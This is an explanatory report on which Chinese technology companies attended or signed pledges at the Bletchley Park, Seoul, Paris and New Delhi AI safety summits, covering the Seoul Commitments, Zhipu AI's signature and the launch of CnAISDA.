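# Chinese technology companies at the international AI safety summits

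## Which Chinese companies were invited to Bletchley Park, and who represented them?

The AI safety summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. Britain held the first on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second on 21 and 22 May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme*. France held one in Paris in February 2025, and India held one in New Delhi in February 2026.

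The first summit focused on "frontier AI", the organisers' term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. In late 2023 that meant GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, and its equivalents. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit concentrated on these models because the technology was moving quickly and its dangers were hard to foresee, since they depend on how a system's design, training data and uses interact.

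Alibaba and Tencent were on Britain's list for Bletchley Park. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group from Hangzhou that develops the Qwen family of models. Tencent, in Shenzhen, runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, and develops the Hunyuan models. Zhipu AI, a Beijing model developer that now also uses the name Z.ai, was not on the list, but six months later it signed the Seoul Commitments, a voluntary pledge by AI companies.

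### The published list

In late October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which ran the summit, was still saying that it did not confirm attendees, Byline Times (2023) reported. The British government published the guest list on 31 October, the day before the summit opened.

Alibaba and Tencent are the only Chinese names among the 40 listed under industry in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Chinese government appears among the 27 visiting governments. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, appear under academia and civil society. Most countries had fewer than two industry names. Half of the industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*. The other Asian companies were Naver and Samsung from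 South Korea and Sony from Japan.

The large Chinese developers Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Zhipu AI do not appear under any heading. Baidu's absence is the most surprising. *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described its Ernie Bot as China's equivalent of ChatGPT, though a weaker one.

The list covers organisations that had confirmed they were coming, so it does not show who was invited but declined. Baidu may have declined an invitation or never received one. Alibaba and Tencent were presumably invited, since they had confirmed their places and the government chose its guests. But no published document lists the invitations. An MP asked for both the invitation list and the attendance list on 22 November 2023. The reply six days later, republished on the Parallel Parliament website as *AI Safety Summit* (2023),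 covered only attendance and referred back to the list of organisations.

The closest thing to a published selection rule is the government's answer to an earlier question about BGI, a Chinese genomics group. The MP asked whether Britain had invited BGI, its subsidiaries or the companies in which it had invested. In its answer, on Parallel Parliament, the government neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that around 100 participants could attend, including "companies at the cutting edge of frontier AI", and that national security had played a part in choosing them. BGI is not on the list. National security might also explain Huawei's absence, since Britain had already barred the company from its 5G networks over its ties to the Chinese state, but nobody has said so in the published answers.

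### Who came for Alibaba and Tencent

It is fairly well established that Alibaba and Tencent sent people. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Chen and Goh of Reuters reported that Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, would represent China. One of their sources, who asked not to be named, said people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent would join him. Neither company replied to Reuters. In a follow-up, Reuters reported that Chinese state television had confirmed that Wu would lead a delegation.

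Those reports describe plans. Better evidence comes from *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue that Concordia AI published after the summit. It lists representatives of Alibaba and Tencent among the Chinese attendees, along with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. Because Tse attended and Concordia AI follows Chinese AI companies closely, the newsletter is unlikely to be wrong on this point. However, it names only two of the Chinese attendees, Tse and Wu.

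The two companies' representatives are still unidentified. Limited searches of the British government's site, ministers' written answers, and English and Chinese press coverage found no name or job title for anyone from either firm. The searches did not cover the companies' own websites, where an old news item could give a name or title.

The official list includes no individuals. In January 2024 an MP asked the department to publish the names of each organisation's and government's attendees. Saqib Bhatti, then a minister there, answered on 24 January that a more detailed list would follow "in due course" and that officials were following data-protection procedures in the meantime (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Summit*, 2024). He also described the existing list more carefully than in November, as organisations that had confirmed their attendance beforehand rather than organisations "which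 attended".

The fuller list does not seem to have been published. In a copy stored in January 2026, the last entry in the update log for the introduction page of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) is dated 31 October 2023 and records the addition of the organisations. The only freedom-of-information release about Bletchley Park that the searches found, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024), gives the department's spending on the summit, £27.7 million, but no names.

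Chinese coverage is no more helpful. *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* (Cui and Chen, 2023), a report from the *Global Times* group, mentions executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Tesla and Google. From China, it names Wu and includes an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It mentions nobody from Alibaba or Tencent, even though both companies attended.

The missing names matter because the representatives' rank would suggest how seriously each company took the meeting. The word "representatives" could cover both a chief scientist and a government-relations manager from a London office. It is also unclear in what capacity they came. Reuters' source described them as joining Wu, while Britain listed them as industry guests in their own right. Wu, the vice minister, spoke for the Chinese government at the opening session, and there is no evidence that he was also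 speaking for the companies.

According to Henshall, Wu used the speech to defend the open release of AI models, which some in the West were growing wary of, and to say that all nations have a right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, an analyst whom Henshall interviewed, took the remark about rights as an allusion to American limits on chip exports. Alibaba and Tencent had an obvious interest in both open models and chip exports, but there is no record of what their representatives thought or whether they said anything.

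### What the companies could take part in

About 150 representatives took part in the summit over the two days, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), somewhat more than the 100 or so that ministers had planned for. The first day was for companies. After the opening session, participants split into eight closed roundtables. Four dealt with the risks of misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of human control, and harm to society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do.

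Zeng Yi chaired the roundtable on jumps in capability. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists the other chairs as ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain, Britain's chief scientific adviser, and three people from Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and the non-profit Partnership on AI. No company, American or Chinese, chaired a roundtable, so Chinese companies were not singled out for exclusion. The document also summarises each discussion, but the summaries don't attribute remarks to participants or show which roundtables Alibaba and Tencent joined.

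Two of the discussions were directly relevant to Chinese developers. Zeng's group concluded that open models help transparency and research, but that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after its release. It wanted further debate on how to balance these benefits and risks. The group on developers' duties, chaired by Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, found that companies' safety policies were improving but had to develop further within "months, not years". Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published such policies on 27 October, but no Chinese company had. According to the chair's summary, participants also urged all frontier developers to develop and publish such policies, though this was not binding.

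On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised the risks of frontier AI and agreed to work together to understand them. The declaration assigns a particularly strong responsibility to developers of frontier AI, but companies were not parties to it, so Alibaba and Tencent signed nothing at the summit. The declaration is not binding on governments either. Matt Clifford, one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week later that it was a communiqué and not a treaty.

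On the second day Britain ran two meetings side by side, which caused some confusion at the time. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired one, for "like-minded" governments and a few developers. It produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing new AI models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society. *Safety Testing* lists ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately. Eight are from the United States, counting xAI, and the other two are the British-based Google DeepMind and the French firm Mistral AI. The eleven governments or blocs listed are the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Neither China nor any Chinese company is listed.

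Journalists noticed that Wu was no longer on the public programme. The next day, the Chinese science ministry said Wu, its vice minister, had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British and would not say why China had not backed the testing plan. A British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries.

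Clifford clarified most of this on 8 November, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Wu had been at the other meeting, which Donelan chaired and to which Britain had invited ministers from all 28 countries. That meeting agreed to commission a report on the state of the science from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and China supported it. The headline on the Reuters story was therefore misleading, because China took part in a meeting of ministers, not the leaders' session. According to Clifford, China had not rejected the testing plan either, because Britain had never meant to include China in that conversation.

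Neither meeting included Alibaba or Tencent. Donelan's was for countries only. Sunak's had a separate invitation list of nine developers (Clifford counted Google once): the seven that had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House earlier in the year, plus Mistral and xAI. All nine accepted the testing plan, though Clifford acknowledged that they could withdraw from it at any time.

Clifford gave MPs two reasons for leaving Chinese companies out. The first was trust, because this kind of testing is intrusive and Britain wanted to arrange it with countries that shared its values and already worked with it on security. The second was jurisdiction. Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it, so the two groups operated in "two separate universes".

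The argument from trust is stronger than the jurisdictional argument. The jurisdictional argument was a fair rough description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits badly with what the summit had concluded the day before. The roundtable on international action, chaired by Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, had found that a system built in one country can quickly be used in another, and that open models spread especially fast. Aaron Bell, an MP on the committee, made the related point to Clifford that the separation between the two markets could change.

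Clifford also said that the few companies able to train models at the largest scale were all in the United States, London or China, and that anyone building close enough to the frontier ought to join the testing agreement "or something like it". Together, these statements support eventually including at least some Chinese companies in the agreement, though Clifford did not draw that conclusion. Clifford thought the most one could hope for was that Chinese and Western testing standards would grow more alike over time, with China's government dealing with its own companies.

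### The dispute over inviting China

The political argument in Britain focused on the Chinese state rather than the companies. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced the invitation in September 2023 and said that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks while excluding one of the leading AI nations, as HuffPost UK reported. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had already argued that China was a threat and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak". One source in Chen and Goh's report said that Britain had initially invited President Xi Jinping, and described a big discussion over whether to invite any Chinese officials.

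Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to him in October asking him to reconsider China's invitation. She wanted Britain to work with its allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", as quoted in Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), and warned elsewhere of China's "fundamentally different attitude" to AI. Sunak held firm, saying in a speech on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. The same day, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

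This reflected a disagreement about what a safety summit involves. Truss had a point if such talks give away technical knowledge or lend respectability to a government that uses AI for surveillance. But if participants only compare notes on shared dangers, a meeting without China is much less useful. A British minister quoted in City A.M.'s *UK minister* defended the invitation by saying that the talks would cover safety and not new advances, which Britain would share only with allies. Britain applied the same logic to the split on the second day, when Chinese officials and companies could join the general discussion but only allies could join the part that touched on national security.

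Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, published an analysis two days before the summit that supported inviting China. It conceded that the invitation looked inconsistent, because the government had called China an "epoch-defining" challenge in its own strategy and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange. But it argued that Britain could hardly lead on AI governance while ignoring China, which was among the leaders in AI and had already written detailed rules for the technology, with effects beyond its borders. It also argued that a Chinese delegation would give the event some weight, since several G7 leaders were apparently going to stay away. Chatham House wanted the government to take a long-term approach, win over the doubters at home and among its allies, and stay careful about the risks.

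When the summit ended, Sunak said that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong". China's signature showed that the second group was wrong, at least about a declaration that Clifford said had to stay "relatively high-level". But Truss's objection concerned China's intentions, and signing a non-binding text is weak evidence of those.

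Outside experts were also divided. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that China's presence was important because it and the United States were the two main developers of such models. Drexel thought that anyone who saw the two countries coming together at Bletchley Park had missed the larger picture of a near economic war over chips. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative answered that Washington and Moscow had co-operated on nuclear non-proliferation while getting on badly in almost everything else. A year later the Carnegie Endowment (2024) judged the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct", though Carnegie was hardly neutral, since it had been invited itself and had supplied the chair of a roundtable.

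## What did Zhipu AI sign in Seoul, and why did Alibaba and Tencent not sign?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced a pledge called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among the 16 signatories announced that day. Britain had given Chinese companies nothing to sign at Bletchley Park six months earlier. Tencent took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign. Alibaba is not listed as a signatory or a participant.

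### What the Seoul Commitments ask for

The pledge has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes" covering risk management, accountability and transparency. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents.

Five of the eight paragraphs deal with risk. Under them, a company assesses the dangers of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and monitors how close its models are to them. It has to explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It also describes the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In the last of the five paragraphs, it promises to keep investing in all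 of this.

A developer might decide, for example, that it would be intolerable for a model to give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon. It would test the model for that ability and, if it found it, add safeguards and go ahead only if it judged the remaining risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguards could reduce the risk that far, the developer would be committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

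The second outcome, accountability, requires companies to assign staff and resources to these tasks and keep their internal governance under review. Under the third, they report publicly on what they are doing, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information. They also explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics help assess their models.

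Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, showing how they had done all this. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses) and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

The pledge is voluntary. Nobody inspects the companies, there is no penalty for breaking it, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* relayed the technology site Ars Technica's point that it was unclear how anyone would hold the companies to account. Bengio, who was leading the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley Park, welcomed the pledge but said regulation would "obviously" be needed too.

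Another, less obvious gap is that the promises apply only to frontier models, so a developer slightly behind OpenAI or Google could argue that none of its models are advanced enough to count. That argument would be awkward for a company that had chosen to sign, but the text allows it.

Under the Commitments, each company should also take advice on its thresholds, where appropriate, from its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. The thresholds should fit the international agreements that government has joined. Zhipu AI's home government is China's, so signing did not make the company answerable to Britain or South Korea.

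### Zhipu AI's signature

The UK government's 21 May announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, includes a statement from Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng (listed as Peng Zhang). It does not specify who approved the pledge inside each company.

Zhang spoke about artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said it could transform many parts of life but brought a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", and that developers should prioritize measures to align AI with human values. He did not mention thresholds, halting development or a safety framework. Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI said he looked forward to discussing his company's framework in France, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI mentioned OpenAI's existing one. But the statements from the two signatories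 in the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, were about as general as Zhang's, so the lack of detail in his is not strong evidence of reluctance.

Zhipu AI, though not one of China's technology giants, ranked third in market share among Chinese suppliers of language models to businesses, according to Singer's Carnegie Endowment article *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). Its investors included Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi, according to *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 cos* (2024), a Reuters report carried in The Financial Express. Investing in Zhipu does not commit Alibaba or Tencent to anything, because the promises cover only the signatories' own models.

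The British government emphasized the Chinese signature. It said the 16 companies represented the most significant AI companies in the world, which was an exaggeration because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not signed. Singer calls the absence of most Chinese firms a "substantial limitation", because China is one of the two countries that matter most in frontier AI.

In the British announcement, three Chinese experts also welcomed the pledge. One of them, Zeng Yi, who had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park, asked for thresholds that would work across companies and countries. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), an article in China's state-owned *China Daily*, reported Zhipu AI's agreement in one neutral sentence and did not mention Alibaba or Tencent.

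### Who took part in the summit

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes Tencent, the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, all of which were also on the Bletchley Park list. It does not include Zhipu AI or Alibaba.

Fourteen of the 16 companies that signed the pledge are on the participants list. The two missing are Zhipu AI and Inflection AI, an American company. Tencent and two South Korean companies, LG AI Research and SK Telecom, took part but did not sign. Since Chinese and non-Chinese companies alike could sign without taking part, or take part without signing, Zhipu AI's absence from the list does not cast doubt on its signature. Nor can Tencent's participation be taken as support for the pledge.

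The format of the summit may explain some of the mismatch. The first day was a virtual session for national leaders and a "select number" of industry leaders, according to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Ministers met in person on the second day, joined by 22 people from companies, universities and civil society, according to Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. Concordia AI says it was one of ten academic and civil-society organisations invited. If each of those ten sent one person, about a dozen places were left for companies, but the participants list includes 17 companies, so some of them probably joined only online.

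Tencent apparently attended the ministers' sessions. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists it among the main participants. This is good evidence because Japan's government was there. A Korean report, Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, leaves Tencent out, but it names only eight companies and also omits IBM and Cohere, which are on the Japanese list. Neither source names Tencent's representative.

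There is also no public account of what that person said, but Brian Tse of Concordia AI published his remarks to the ministers. He called for internationally agreed red lines for AI, continuous testing to see whether models were approaching them, and shared plans for what to do if they were. These ideas are close to those in the Seoul Commitments. His examples of safety testing in China were from a government-affiliated think tank, two state-funded laboratories and several academic groups. He did not mention tests by any Chinese company.

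It is unclear whether anyone from Zhipu AI went to Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that China took part in person, with representatives of "top companies" present. Tencent is the only Chinese company on the summit list, so the plural may just be loose wording. But South Korea also held an AI Global Forum at the same location on the second day, with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Another Chinese company could have attended the forum without being on the summit list.

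### The business pledge and the ministers' statement

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that Chinese representatives and China-based AI companies went to the ministers' session and the forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements". The published lists of signatories contradict this on both counts.

The forum's business statement, the Seoul AI Business Pledge of 22 May, was milder than the Seoul Commitments. Companies promised to support safety research, work on ways to label AI-generated content, help smaller firms and spread the benefits of AI. They did not promise to set thresholds or hold back a dangerous model. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called the pledge voluntary.

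The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) names all 14 companies that joined the pledge, six South Korean and eight North American. The copy in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) lists the same companies, plus the American firm Cisco, which joined that August. Neither lists a Chinese company. The Canadian authors may have been thinking of Zhipu AI, but that is only one company, and it signed a different document, the Seoul Commitments, which was announced a day earlier.

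China's government did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement either. The British announcement and the Japanese record both list the same 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, without China. China was the only one of the 20 governments on the participants list that did not sign. Eight other countries signed without being on that list.

The ministers' statement covered much the same subject as the companies' pledge. Its signatories agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make chemical weapons or can escape human oversight. China did not sign it, though it had signed the more general Bletchley Declaration six months before. The British said that China had engaged in the discussions and that they looked forward to more, but they did not explain why it had not signed.

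The leaders of ten countries and the European Union had agreed a separate Seoul Declaration the day before, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China was absent because, according to CSIS, it was invited only to the ministers' meeting.

### Why other Chinese companies stayed out

Neither Alibaba nor Tencent seems to have said publicly why it did not sign. The most useful evidence is from Singer, who reports that the creators of the Seoul Commitments realised how much Chinese companies' support would matter and approached them before the summit. He argues that the low turnout was "not necessarily due to lack of interest".

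This makes it unlikely that the organisers forgot about China. But Singer does not name the companies they approached or describe the replies, so it is not certain that Alibaba or Tencent was among them. An approach also would not show that the companies were interested. Better evidence that Alibaba and Tencent were willing to make safety promises came in December 2024, when both joined a similar Chinese pledge, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes.

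Singer's comparison of the two pledges suggests that red lines might have been the obstacle in Seoul, though he was explaining why the pledges' contents differ, not who signed. The Seoul Commitments are mainly about red lines, unlike the Chinese pledge. Red lines could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies had hurt confidence. A large company would have had little reason to volunteer for a stricter rule than its government was asking for.

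Another possibility is that the companies preferred to wait for a Chinese version. Singer says China tends to launch its own initiative before moving towards an international one, because an idea with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. For instance, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. He also says that Chinese industry has more explicit ties to government than Western industry does, and that its joint initiatives usually follow official priorities. If so, Alibaba and Tencent might well have hesitated over a pledge organised by two foreign governments.

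China's refusal to join the ministers' statement on thresholds fits both explanations. But Beijing cannot have been firmly against companies signing, or Zhipu AI probably wouldn't have signed and *China Daily* probably wouldn't have reported it so calmly. No published evidence shows that officials told any company not to sign.

Size may have mattered too. MiniMax and 01.AI, the two Chinese companies that joined later, were start-ups like Zhipu AI. A young company probably gains more than Tencent would from being listed alongside OpenAI and Google, and it has less existing business to put at risk. This is a guess from three cases, but it would explain why Alibaba and Tencent invested in signatories but did not sign themselves.

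Alibaba and Tencent were still not on the list of signatories in February 2025, almost nine months after the Seoul summit. The simplest explanation for their absence in May 2024 would be that the organisers asked too late for a big company to get approval in time, but the list stayed open after that. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows an update on 7 February 2025, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the additions as MiniMax, 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI.

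## Which Chinese companies took part in the Paris and New Delhi summits?

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul Commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, develops language and video models. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, develops the Yi models. With Zhipu AI, that made three Chinese signatories out of the 20 counted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

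MLex called this a significant increase in Chinese representation. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by a newsletter writer who attended several side events, says the organisers updated the web page without a public announcement. By contrast, when Zhipu AI signed in 2024, the British government published a statement from the company's chief executive.

Sources disagree about when the two companies signed. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) say in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the companies signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The British update shows that both had agreed before the summit began. They could have done that from China, so their signatures don't show that anyone from either company went to Paris.

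### Who went to Paris

The Paris summit on 10 and 11 February was much larger than the first two and had a broader subject. Dawn's *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) said that France expected thousands of people, including leaders from around 100 countries. France called it the AI Action Summit, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interprets the new name as a move from an exclusive focus on safety towards the adoption of AI. Many of the Chinese attendees had the same impression, according to Geopolitechs.

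China sent a more senior official than the vice minister who had led its delegation at Bletchley Park. Zhang Guoqing, a vice-premier and member of the Communist Party's Politburo, attended as President Xi Jinping's special representative, according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). Zhang said that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI. Geopolitechs still described the delegation as "quite low-key".

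There is much less evidence on companies. Geopolitechs says that several Chinese AI companies "made an appearance at the summit", which deserves some weight because the writer was in Paris. But the article doesn't name any company representatives or say whether they spoke. It next mentions the signatures of MiniMax and 01.AI, and then Baidu and Lenovo joining an environmental coalition. A company could sign or join without sending anyone, so some or all of the companies that "made an appearance" may not have attended in person.

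Britain published lists of participating organisations for Bletchley Park and Seoul. No similar list has been found for Paris, so it is hard to tell whether a company was absent or attended without attracting attention.

Limited searches found no evidence that Alibaba or Tencent attended, but that is only weak evidence that they didn't. Tencent's presence in Seoul is known from an official list and a Japanese ministry's record, not from press coverage, so the press could easily have missed a similar visit to Paris.

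### Baidu and Lenovo

In Paris, Baidu and the computer maker Lenovo joined the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI as founding members, according to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Baidu had taken no visible part in the first two summits. Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are not on the coalition's list of founding members.

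France launched the coalition with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency for digital technology. It had 91 partners, including companies, governments, research institutes and investors. They agreed to work together on AI's environmental effects, such as data centres' use of electricity and water. The announcement covers measurement, technical standards and research, but includes no request for companies to test their models for severe risks or hold back a dangerous one.

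Joining the environmental coalition is therefore not a substitute for signing the Seoul Commitments. Some companies did both, including Nvidia, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI and the South Korean firm Naver, but none of the Chinese companies did. Baidu and Lenovo, unlike the three start-ups that signed the Commitments, are large, established businesses with a commercial interest in data centres or the machines inside them. The coalition probably also seemed safer to join, since it had no red lines and dealt with a subject on which China and Europe already co-operated.

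### Whether DeepSeek attended

DeepSeek, a developer from Hangzhou, was the most talked-about Chinese company. In January 2025 it had shaken financial markets by releasing R1, an open model that worked through problems step by step and performed well at low cost.

Fortune (2025) reported on 4 February that President Emmanuel Macron's office was holding "talks" about hosting DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Three days later, Dawn reported that Macron had invited Liang, who had not yet confirmed. Just before the summit, the Associated Press, in a report carried by DT Next, said that Liang had been invited but that it was still unclear whether he would come.

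Only one source suggests that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended the Paris summit. It is a short TMTPost news item of 11 February 2025, *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris*. Its text doesn't support the headline, because it says only that Liang "was invited as one of the key guests" and mentions no session, meeting or remark.

It is well established that Liang was invited, but not that he attended. Journalists had been asking about him for a week and would almost certainly have noticed him at the summit, so he probably stayed away. Geopolitechs' account of the Chinese presence doesn't mention DeepSeek. A less prominent employee could still have gone.

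### The launch of CnAISDA

The main Chinese announcement in Paris came from research institutions. At an official side event on 11 February, they presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, and ten jurisdictions had one by the Paris summit, according to Singer and colleagues.

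China had a practical reason to want an AI safety institute. When an international network of these institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among its ten initial members, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, attributes this at least partly to the lack of a Chinese institute. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who is now at Tsinghua University, explained China's choice of a network at a panel before the summit. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she said that there were already lots of institutes and that the word "network" emphasised collaboration.

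No company appears among the eight members that DigiChina found on CnAISDA's website:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry
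- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which is also under that ministry

Two sources leave slight doubt about whether the association's members included companies. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, lists essentially the same eight members but ends with "etc." MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025) describes the members as coming from "industry, academia, and research institutions". "Industry" may refer only to the two bodies under the industry ministry, since neither source names a company.

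#### Who spoke at the event

The organisers counted more than 60 experts from around the world. Their list of institutions includes no Chinese company, but it does include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The organisers introduced one of the speakers, Tang Jie, as a professor of computer science at Tsinghua, but he is also chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Zhipu AI grew out of research at Tsinghua.

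Tang described five levels on the way to artificial general intelligence: pre-trained language models, alignment and reasoning, self-learning, self-perception and consciousness. He put current systems between the second and third. He also called for safety strategies covering models, individuals and nations, and for development that is "safe, controllable, and free of hallucinations". The organisers' summary doesn't mention Zhipu AI or its promises under the Seoul Commitments. Tang is the closest to a Chinese company speaker at Paris in the available accounts, but his talk isn't evidence that Zhipu AI sent a representative.

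Wei Liang, a vice-president of the state think tank CAICT, spoke most directly about Chinese companies' safety work. Wei said that industry had responded "proactively" to the need for AI safety, and gave a safety pledge as one example. This was presumably the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, which Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and 14 other companies had joined in December 2024. Wei was describing the companies' work to a foreign audience, but there is no sign that they had asked CAICT to speak for them.

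#### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA launched with very few resources of its own. DigiChina found that its website was only in English, had many broken links, and listed ten experts but no director. Four months later, Singer and colleagues still found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. By comparison, Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs calls CnAISDA a loose network without a secretariat and questions whether a list of well-known institutions will achieve much without a clear agenda or authority.

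CnAISDA's relationship with the government is also unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support, and Singer and colleagues find such claims credible, but they couldn't establish which department provided the support. They suggest it might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Consistent with this, Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, reports that the head of one of the commission's centres later spoke at CnAISDA's session in Shanghai in July 2025, where CAICT and other institutions also released an expanded version of the companies' pledge.

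In Geopolitechs' view, China chose a network because the research institutions lacked a single leader and the government may not have decided what it wanted. Singer and colleagues emphasise the advantages for Beijing, which did not have to pick a winner among the groups competing for the role and kept its options open on regulation. Both explanations could easily be true, since an undecided government has good reason to keep its options open.

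CnAISDA doesn't test models, unlike the British and American institutes, which do so with developers. This is its most important limit for Chinese companies. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory, run their own tests, which range from checking for output that the government considers harmful to China's image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. But CnAISDA's launch created no new testing body and no new obligations for companies. Geopolitechs wrote that CnAISDA was unlikely to start testing models in the short term.

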